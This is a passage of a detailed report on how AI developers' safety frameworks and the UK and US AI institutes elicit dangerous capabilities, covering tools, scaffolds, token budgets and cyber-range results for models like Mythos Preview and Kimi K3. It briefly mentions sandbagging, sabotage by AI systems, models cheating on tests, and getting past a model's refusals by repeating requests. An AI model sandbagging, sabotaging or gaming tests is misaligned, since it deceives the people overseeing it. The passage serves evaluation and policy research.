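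Anthropic planned its tests of autonomy with advice from ARC Evals, which later became METR. The model would get a command line connected to the internet, about $1,000 of computation per attempt and ten attempts at each task. A person would read the transcripts to catch spurious failures. Much of METR's method was in Anthropic's policy six months before METR published its guidelines. Because the same group advised on the policy and wrote the guidelines, the agreement between them is not independent evidence that the method works.

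OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation as a feature of all three frameworks, although the passages it quotes from OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not mention tools.

At a summit in Seoul that May, the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary commitments by 16 organisations, including all three of these developers. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), the organisations agreed to assess risks before release, set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close their models come to those thresholds. They also agreed to consider results from internal and external tests "as appropriate" and to take account of emerging best practice.

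The commitments do not mention tools, scaffolds or elicitation, so a company that tested its model only in a chat window would not clearly break them. The signatories had until the next summit, in France, to publish their own safety frameworks, and each could decide how thoroughly to equip the models it tested.

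## What do developers' safety frameworks require?

The Seoul commitments contain nothing about tools, so any rule on tool access has to come from the companies' own frameworks. OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the best scaffolds available at the time. Anthropic's policy had a rule covering scaffolds and tool use until February 2026, when the company rewrote the policy and left the rule out. Both documents are voluntary, and each company can revise its own.

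### OpenAI's first version

OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if the risk was high or lower.

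OpenAI said it would rate a model without its safeguards by testing the "worst known case" in each area. Testers would use base models with carefully written prompts, and also versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse. OpenAI mentioned "language model programs", an early term for software that calls a model repeatedly, as one way to bring out more ability, but its description of the procedure covered only prompts and fine-tuning. A tester could have followed that description without giving the model a command line, unless the threshold mentioned tools, as several did.

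OpenAI promised to repeat the tests as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. It named two triggers: a major algorithmic breakthrough and a more than twofold rise in effective compute, which counts both the computation used in training and improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Neither trigger clearly covers a better scaffold.

### The April 2025 version

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added scaffolds to the testing rule. OpenAI now wants its tests to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model (its account of who might cause a harm and how) could get out of the model it plans to release. It lists three measures: using the most capable system settings, testing a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and using "the best presently-available scaffolds".

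OpenAI aims for a test setup near the top of A, the inability claim's set of setups that the threat actor could supply. Its wording gives testers a stopping point, at least for scaffolds, because they need only use the best that exist at the time of testing. Google DeepMind's similar standard has no such stopping point.

Testers still have to find out which scaffold is best. The GAIA results suggest that the best scaffold varies between models, and OpenAI does not state how many testers should compare. It also does not mention token budgets or numbers of attempts, although the most capable settings presumably include a high level of reasoning.

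While OpenAI made scaffolds part of its rule, it made fine-tuning for misuse conditional. In 2023 it planned to test fine-tuned versions routinely. In version 2 of its framework, it tailors testing to the access people will have, and gives the example of fine-tuning a model when it plans to release the weights. This makes sense if users can reach the model only through OpenAI's service, but it doesn't account for someone stealing the weights, as Anthropic's policy at the time did.

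Version 2 also has better rules for when new tests are needed. OpenAI must reassess a released model if a significant change in its deployment means the earlier findings no longer reasonably apply. Examples are letting customers fine-tune the model and adding significant new features, which could include a powerful new tool. The framework also covers any agent that substantially extends what AI systems can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it.

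### A lower bound that can end the inquiry

OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and other methods keep improving. Barnett and Thiergart had reached the same conclusion about capability tests in general. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account, watches for new techniques and reassesses its tests as needed.

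OpenAI's testing process has two stages. Every covered model first goes through automated tests, for which OpenAI has set "indicative thresholds", the scores at which a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If the committee wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. If the scores are below the thresholds, the committee may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

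A result that OpenAI calls a lower bound can therefore settle the question. This is reasonable only if the indicative thresholds are low enough to allow for whatever better elicitation would add. That allowance is the safety margin M from the inability argument, and OpenAI gives neither a figure for it nor a method for calculating one.

OpenAI mentions an upper bound only for sandbagging, when a model underperforms on purpose. If a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI lists two potential responses: finding a form of elicitation that overcomes it, or using a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored. OpenAI is still researching this area and does not explain how to derive the bound.

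A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the framework's clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together. But it criticized OpenAI for not stating how sure it had to be that its safeguards were adequate, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The same objection applies to elicitation, because OpenAI describes what testers should approximate but not how close they have to get.

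### Thresholds that include tools

Some of OpenAI's capability thresholds describe a model that already has tools. The table compares the relevant ones in the two versions.

| Threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High | A "tool-augmented model" develops valuable exploits against hardened targets by itself, or the model carries out such an attack from a detailed strategy. | The model automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. |
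| Cybersecurity, Critical | A "tool-augmented model" develops working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or the model invents and executes new attack strategies from a general goal. | The same, except that "all software" becomes many hardened, critical systems in real use. |
| Biology, Critical | Among other routes, the model "can be connected to tools and equipment" and completes the whole production of a threat without human help. | The route remains, now for biological threats only. |
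| Autonomy, Medium | Among other routes, the model completes well-specified coding tasks "with basic scaffolding". | OpenAI abolished the medium level and split up the autonomy category. |

If a threshold is defined by what a model can do with tools, a test without tools doesn't measure whether the model meets it. OpenAI's first Critical threshold for cybersecurity is defined this way. Suppose a model with no command line fails to write a working exploit. OpenAI can't cite that failure as evidence that the model is below the threshold. The elicitation rule leads to the same conclusion less directly, since a tester must first argue that an attacker would have a command line.

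Dropping "tool-augmented" from the High level for cybersecurity probably changed little. A model that only writes text cannot automate a whole cyber operation, so the new wording still implies tool access.

The biology threshold is much harder to test. A complete test would connect the model to laboratory equipment and let it attempt the whole process, which would be dangerous if the model succeeded. The biology tests OpenAI describes are more limited, covering the model's knowledge of five stages, from the first idea to release, and how well it works directly with relevant tools, for example to order materials over the internet. Failing these tests is only indirect evidence of what the model could do in a fully equipped laboratory. A model can also reach Critical in biology without any equipment, by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

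The tools mentioned in the High threshold for biology are those a novice would have without the model. The threshold is based on how much the model helps a novice, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This comparison doesn't limit which tools testers may give the model.

### OpenAI's changes in 2026

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators. It serves as OpenAI's published framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and as the public summary of the framework that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

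The new document keeps the lower-bound principle, and its top tier for cyber offence still refers to a "tool-augmented model". In it, OpenAI promises "state-of-the-art" evaluations but omits the sentence about the best available scaffolds. OpenAI's most specific statement about scaffolds is therefore in its voluntary framework but not in the public document it wrote to meet legal requirements. A regulator could still point out that OpenAI says the two frameworks together describe its practices.

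The regulatory document goes further in one respect. OpenAI says that it includes "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. OpenAI again does not say how large the margins are, and it does not present this precaution as a rule for every case.

When OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, but gave no date. It wanted the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and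 security measures together across training and deployment, and to better reflect what future models can do and where they operate. The announcement did not mention changing the rules on elicitation.

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. OpenAI said that "with the right tools and access" Astra could find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without step-by-step human direction. This description closely follows the April 2025 threshold, which also refers to tools.

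A positive finding like this doesn't depend on the best-scaffold rule, because one good setup is enough. It means that, for cybersecurity, OpenAI can no longer argue that its most capable model is safe because it is unable to do harm, and has to rely on safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is therefore about containing models during research, monitoring them during internal use and preventing misuse after release. The elicitation rule still matters for weaker models and for the capabilities that OpenAI has not yet found in Astra.

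### Anthropic's early numbers

Anthropic began with much more specific rules. Its 2023 policy included detailed plans for autonomy tests, along with general rules for testing. According to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), testers were to use 1% of compute for elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model should still be below the threshold after considerably more scaling.

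Anthropic removed both figures in version 2.0 (October 2024). It explained that specific methods may become outdated as research advances, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It replaced the figures with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries and to informally estimate how much scores would rise with further progress.

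In the same month, Anthropic reported on its compliance with the old policy and said that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as generating several answers and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason in writing. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer because its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

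This record supports Anthropic's claim that nobody knew how to apply the buffer rule properly. It also supports making rules specific, because Anthropic could identify and admit the shortfall only because the rule gave a figure to compare its tests with. Whether a test falls short of a rule to match likely adversaries is a matter of judgement.

To improve elicitation, Anthropic's new policy also allowed six months between tests instead of three, so that testers would not have to rush. The latest round under the old policy had finished three days late because the team was still refining its methods.

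### The elicitation clause of version 2.2

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has the most complete elicitation rule of any version since the policy dropped the figures. The changelog lists no change to elicitation in versions 2.1 or 2.2, so the rule probably dates from October 2024.

Under the policy, Anthropic could keep a model under lighter safeguards only if it showed that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless there were surprising advances in "widely accessible post-training enhancements". If the company could not show this, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold, even without evidence that it had.

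The argument required Anthropic to identify the most likely and most serious threats, run tests that gave strong evidence of any skills the model lacked, elicit the model's abilities properly, and forecast how much scores might rise before the next round of tests. During testing, staff had to check that failures came from the model and not from the test design. METR's search for spurious failures has the same purpose.

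For elicitation, Anthropic had to show that researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model on the relevant tasks. The researchers needed enough resources for this finding to apply to realistic attackers. Because an attacker might bypass the safeguards or steal the weights, the researchers had to test a version of the model without safety training, which could hide its abilities.

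The clause then said that Anthropic would "consider" how much a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. The only minimum it set was basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals. That minimum covered training the model to use tools but did not list any tools for testers to supply. METR's guidelines, by comparison, require a command line.

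Anthropic defined "widely accessible" techniques as those available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. This helps determine A, since a tester can ask whether such a group could build a particular scaffold. Anthropic also left a safety margin in case someone stole the model or fine-tuned it through Anthropic's own products in the months after the test, though it acknowledged that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

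Better scaffolds could also trigger a new round of testing. Anthropic promised a comprehensive assessment once a model's effective compute had risen fourfold, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. It measured those improvements in calendar time, which is crude, because it had no better metric. It would therefore retest even an unchanged model after six months, since people would have had time to learn to use it better.

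However, the elicitation clause applied only to Anthropic's capability thresholds, which covered weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. Cyber operations had no threshold. They were on a separate list of capabilities to investigate, for which Anthropic promised specialised tests either before or after release. This was a large gap, because the strongest evidence for the effect of token budgets comes from hacking tasks.

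For AI research, Anthropic used an easier test to rule out both thresholds. It treated a model as below them if the model could not independently complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This leaves a margin until models pass the test, because a model that fails at easier tasks has further to go before it can do the harder ones.

### Version 3 and the Risk Reports

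Anthropic replaced its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. In the new version, the company wrote that it could not "presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. It wrote that developers should instead make a strong argument for safety, in whatever form suits the evidence. The quoted wording was still in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

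Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of the elicitation clause. It does not commit Anthropic to matching realistic attackers, considering scaffolding or fine-tuning a model for tool use before testing it. It mentions elicitation only in the changelog entry on the 1% rule, which Anthropic dropped in 2024. None of the four updates since version 3.0 restored the clause.

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models Anthropic has released and some that it uses only internally. For each model, Anthropic will document its capability evaluations and their results, the threats it considered and the safeguards in place. It will also estimate the remaining risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis.

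Anthropic commits to "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. Its experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the methods and gaps in the evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. Colleagues might well notice poor elicitation, but the policy gives them no standard to judge it against and does not require the report to describe the tools, scaffold or token budget behind each result.

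Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy describes threat actors more specifically than tests. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons refers to a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. Testers could work out which tools such a team would buy. To support a claim that a model could not help this team, they would need to test it with specialist software and very large token budgets, though the policy mentions neither.

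Anthropic also relies less than it used to on showing that its models lack dangerous capabilities. For known chemical and biological weapons, it says it will maintain or improve the stronger safeguards it introduced in 2025. One of its two tests for automated AI research is whether AI progress has accelerated dramatically, which depends on the observed or expected pace of progress, not on a model's score in a particular scaffold.

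The policy still gives inability a role in arguments about sabotage by AI systems. Anthropic recommends that developers argue their systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. This argument may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", and would likely include an assessment demonstrating that models lack the ability to carry out such sabotage. However, this is one of the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

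### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic gave three main reasons for rewriting the policy: its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected, governments had been slow to act, and one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards by itself. Anthropic argues in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

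Only the first reason concerns testing. Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available.

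The elicitation clause existed to make failed tests credible, so it had lost much of its purpose in biology, where the models were passing. It still mattered in AI research, because a finding that a model lacks a capability is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

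Neither the announcement nor the changelog explains why Anthropic removed the elicitation clause. The changelog describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement, which does not mention elicitation. In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic listed the 1% rule among its changes and explained that specific methods go out of date. That reasoning applies to a fixed share of compute but not to a duty to match realistic attackers, which becomes more demanding whenever attackers' tools improve.

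Other objections concern the policy as a whole. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. While that promise stood, an under-elicited test could wrongly let development continue. The new policy commits Anthropic to delays only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

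An Anthropic employee replied to this kind of criticism in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said so in the text. This is a fair point about whether the old policy was ever binding, but it is less of an answer on elicitation. Even if the company can revise an elicitation rule, testers know what to do and outsiders know what to look for while it is in force.

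Anthropic acknowledges the main weakness of relying on strong arguments, which is that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would like independent bodies to judge the arguments eventually. In the meantime, a minimum standard for elicitation would have narrowed the disagreement without preventing Anthropic from doing more. The clause may still have an equivalent elsewhere, since Anthropic covers legal requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

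### Firm and soft wording

The companies mix promises with statements of intent, sometimes in the same paragraph. The table separates the two for rules that affect elicitation.

| Framework | Firm wording | Softer wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | "Will" test models with tailored prompts and versions fine-tuned for misuse | Language model programs "may" bring out more ability |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Puts every covered model through automated tests and treats any one elicitation as a lower bound | Tests are "intended to" approximate what an adversary could extract, including by using the best scaffolds |
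| OpenAI, May 2026 (for regulators) | Treats any one elicitation as a lower bound | Margins are to be "appropriate", with no size given |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | "Will need to" demonstrate that researchers cannot elicit useful results, and "will perform" basic fine-tuning for tool use | "Will also consider" gains from scaffolding |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Will" document capability evaluations and their results | Recommends that developers "should" make strong arguments for safety |

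Anthropic's 2025 clause contained the firmest promise, because it required a demonstration and specified what would happen if the company could not provide one. But the promise concerned the result, and the clause treated scaffolding only as something to consider in reaching it. OpenAI's 2025 framework is firmer on scaffolds. Although the relevant sentence begins with what the tests are intended to do, it then describes using the best scaffolds as something OpenAI does. If OpenAI tested a model with an obviously inferior scaffold, critics could fairly say that it had departed from its framework.

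The later documents give critics fewer grounds for objection. If Anthropic ran a capability test in a chat window today and reported the result accurately, it would meet version 3.4's requirement to document an evaluation. A critic could object that the test was not "significant effort", or that the argument built on it was weak, but not that Anthropic had broken a rule about tools.

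## How do the UK and US institutes equip the models they test?

For its hardest hacking tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows a model up to 100 million tokens per attempt and usually ten attempts. CAISI, its US counterpart, used the same limits when the two institutes tested a Chinese model together in July 2026. No published rule requires either institute to use these limits. AISI follows its own practice, which it can change at any time, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has issued draft voluntary guidance.

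Developers don't have to submit their models either. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, the British government told Parliament in July 2026 that its approach could eventually include legislation, and at the time AISI was already getting pre-release access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Any such law would have to specify whether it covers only the base model or also an agent with tools, credentials and network access.

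The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework may well contain a rule on tools, but outsiders can't check because the document isn't public.

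### From chat to simulated networks

AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute began by questioning models in a chat. It then moved to capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag", and later to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines.

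In April 2024 AISI released Inspect, its software for running tests, which supported tool use. When it published its thinking on third-party evaluations that October, it said it wanted to start a conversation and was not offering robust recommendations. In November it offered outsiders a bounty for new tests and agent scaffolds.

The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together. They published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 that December. Both models are now far behind the best, so the results are of historical interest, but the tests set a precedent for the institutes' joint work in 2026.

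### The elicitation protocol of July 2025

In July 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an elicitation protocol, a checklist that its Science of Evaluations team had drawn up over two months. AISI said elicitation methods were inconsistent and often failed to carry over from one model or task to another, which made it hard to build on earlier work.

Under the protocol, staff treat each attempt to improve a model's score as an experiment. They establish a baseline to measure what a new prompt or tool adds, choose a type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They also guard against data leakage, such as from improving the agent using the same tasks that later produce its score.

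Other items on the checklist concern the agent. Staff look for egregious failures and fix them, much as METR's testers fix spurious ones. They also check that the agent's use of external tools is appropriate and try every prompting technique that might help, such as having the model reason in writing. They check the tools because an unsuitable one can be worse than none, as with the models that answered general questions less well once they had a weather tool.

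AISI's researchers also report negative results to one another, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. These records could help a reader judge the size of g, the gap between the tested score and the best an attacker could get. If a team tried eight changes to the scaffold and none raised the score, a reader has some reason to think g is small. But AISI presents the reporting as internal knowledge sharing, so outsiders would not normally see the failed attempts.

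AISI describes some of the more intuitive parts of elicitation as "evolving norms", which a working group oversees. AISI's announcement specifies neither a minimum set of tools nor when staff may stop trying to improve the agent. METR's guidelines specify both, with the command line as the minimum and the rule of five causes for deciding when to stop.

The protocol also links elicitation to threat actors, who differ in skill, knowledge and computing power. A tester could imitate a weak attacker by withholding help that attacker would lack, such as an elaborate scaffold or expert prompts. In its published hacking tests, AISI instead grades the tasks by difficulty, from those a data analyst might manage to those that call for ten years' experience in cybersecurity. A model that solves the expert tasks has an expert's skill, but the grade doesn't measure how much skill its user needs.

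### Splitting the tasks

A separate document gives figures for dividing up test tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, issued in July 2026 by a group of government bodies that includes the UK and the US, refers readers to AISI's protocol for more detail. It recommends three separate sets:

- An exploratory set of two to five tasks, for looking closely at how the model behaves.
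- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for trying out prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which testers leave alone until they produce the final score.

This is stricter than METR's division into development and test tasks, but it uses up a lot of tasks. A tester with 100 tasks who sets aside 3 for exploration and 75 for tuning has 22 left for the final score. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is then about 11 percentage points, compared with 5 if all 100 tasks counted. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set matters more, so a tester with very many tasks could use a smaller share for tuning. A cyber range is a single long task and can't be split this way, so testers who improve their agent on one range need another range for the score.

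### Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, is an example of a well-resourced test. AISI explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it network access. On capture-the-flag tasks, the model had five attempts, each of up to 2.5 million tokens on the easier tasks and up to 50 million on the harder ones. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

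The most demanding test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The model had to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps, including exploring the network, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The model had up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

AISI's post on Mythos Preview does not list the model's tools, but McFadyen and colleagues describe the setup of the study that introduced the range. The agent ran in a standard ReAct loop in a virtual environment, with the tools of Kali Linux (an operating system for security testing) and some additional hacking software. Mythos Preview probably had much the same setup. If so, AISI gave the model many tools and a large token budget but a simple scaffold.

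Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone had given it access.

AISI identified two limitations of the test. The range has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts, so the test is easier than a real attack on a well-defended company. The test may also understate the model's ability, because the model was still making progress at 100 million tokens and AISI expected it to do better with more. The first limitation makes the success less alarming. Only the second weakens the evidence from a failure, since a model that cannot get through an undefended network is unlikely to get through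 the same network with defenders.

### A failure that did not last

Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. AISI did not treat this as evidence that the model was bad at such attacks, because the model got stuck in the office-computing part of the range before its skill with industrial systems could matter.

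In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Both versions had the same product name, and AISI notes that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new release. A claim of inability based on the April result would have been out of date within weeks for anyone who had the newer version.

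One success in ten attempts shows that a model can do a task, but ten failures are weak evidence that it can't. A model that succeeds on 15% of its attempts will fail ten in a row about one time in five. More attempts would help and are not very expensive by an attacker's standards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on a range at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 50 attempts would cost about $4,250.

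### Why AISI also runs tests with small budgets

AISI sometimes gives models much less to work with than it could. It measures time horizons with 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold so that it can track progress by comparing new models with old ones. AISI says this setup understates what the best models can do.

The token limit also allows AISI to calculate a time horizon, which it can no longer do without a limit because success rates are too high. Even with 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks in the set, which AISI estimates would each take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of them, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

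The table compares the setups in AISI's 2026 hacking tests.

| Test | Attempts | Tokens per attempt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier capture-the-flag tasks, Mythos Preview | 5 | 2.5 million | Assess one model's abilities |
| Harder capture-the-flag tasks, Mythos Preview | 5 | 50 million | Assess one model's abilities |
| The Last Ones | 10 for the newest models | 100 million | Test a complete attack |
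| Time horizons | Varies | 2.5 million | Follow a trend |
| Hacking tasks, open-weight models | 5 | 2.5 million | Compare models |

Scores from the time-horizon tests accurately measure progress, but they could mislead anyone who used them to show that a model lacks an ability. For example, the token limit alone explains why GPT-5.5 did not succeed every time on its sixth task.

AISI also gave some older models fewer attempts on The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and two others had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only 5 of up to 100 million, so their scores at the 100-million-token budget are less certain than Mythos Preview's.

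### Open-weight models

In July 2026, AISI published a comparison of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. It found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Models had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The comparisons held when AISI used 50 million tokens and the full set of 96 tasks.

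AISI did little to adapt its setup to the open models. It says it "didn't pursue specific elicitation or optimisations" and thinks it therefore slightly underestimated them, but it gives no measurement to support "slightly". *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a paper by AISI researchers, notes that a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

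This was a year after AISI announced its elicitation protocol, which shows how much discretion the institute's own practice leaves. Using one standard setup is defensible for comparing many models, but it would be a poor choice for showing that a model can't do something, especially an open-weight model, which users can keep improving for years. If the missing elicitation work would have helped the open models more than the closed ones, the true gap between them is also shorter than four to seven months.

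GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the model's progress whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A better scaffold might fix a planning problem but probably not a lack of hacking skill, so the finding may not last as long if planning was the cause.

DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates), but AISI got round this by repeating the request a few times.

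### The joint test of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited the institutes to a small selection of tests.

The institutes switched off the safeguards that surround the public versions of the closed US models in the comparison, to measure "maximal capabilities". Kimi K3 kept its own safeguards, but they did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals are unlikely to explain its lower score.

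The table gives Kimi K3's results on a long attack and on a set of shorter tasks.

| | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, tasks ending in full control of the target (of 41) | 0 | 20 on average |

ExploitBench is a public benchmark built from real flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and must turn it into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

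UK AISI and CAISI stress that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the best models, but it completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. A model's best run matters more than its average when evaluators are deciding whether it lacks a capability. The institutes accordingly concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access, which is essentially what AISI had concluded about Mythos Preview in April.

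The ExploitBench result is a more useful negative finding. If the tasks are independent, 0 successes in 41 tasks make it unlikely that the true success rate is above about 7% on similar tasks in the same setup. That calculation accounts for chance but not for what a better scaffold or a larger budget would add. The institutes give a token limit for The Last Ones but not for ExploitBench, and they don't describe the scaffold or tools for either test, so readers can't estimate this elicitation gap.

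### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI had already evaluated other Chinese models on its own. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI tested the model on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. It found the model only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, which it had evaluated earlier, and behind leading US models.

These evaluations mainly rank models against each other, and in the joint test the institutes placed Kimi K3 on a common scale. The scale accounts for how hard each task is, and a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. Kimi K3's position is less certain than the others' because it is based only on ExploitBench.

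Models must be tested under consistent conditions to be ranked. In its work on models that cheat in tests, CAISI suggests that benchmark designers standardise which affordances an agent gets. But a setup that makes two models comparable may not be the best one for either. A ranking can still be right if the tester has under-elicited every model in it, although the same mistake would undermine a claim that one of those models is incapable.

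### NIST AI 800-1: guidance on misuse

NIST's guidance to developers comes closer to the standard required to claim that a model lacks a capability. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, released the second draft of this guidance, NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the guidelines as voluntary best practices. Developers may use other methods and may document why they work at least as well.

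NIST's draft recommends that evaluators maximise the model's performance through prompts, scaffolding, fine-tuning or other means. If a threat actor could apply more effort or resources than the evaluators did, it recommends that they "account for that gap when interpreting evaluation results". This gap is the difference g from the inability argument. The recommendation is sound, but NIST offers no method for estimating the gap.

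NIST's third recommendation affects when the first two apply. NIST suggests that developers start with automated or otherwise cheaper tests, which can indicate that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and move to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. OpenAI's framework has a similar two-stage process. In both, a low score on a cheap test may end the inquiry, so the tools available in that test matter most when the model does badly.

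An appendix describes six kinds of test environment.

| Environment | What the model works with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Fixed questions | A standard public benchmark |
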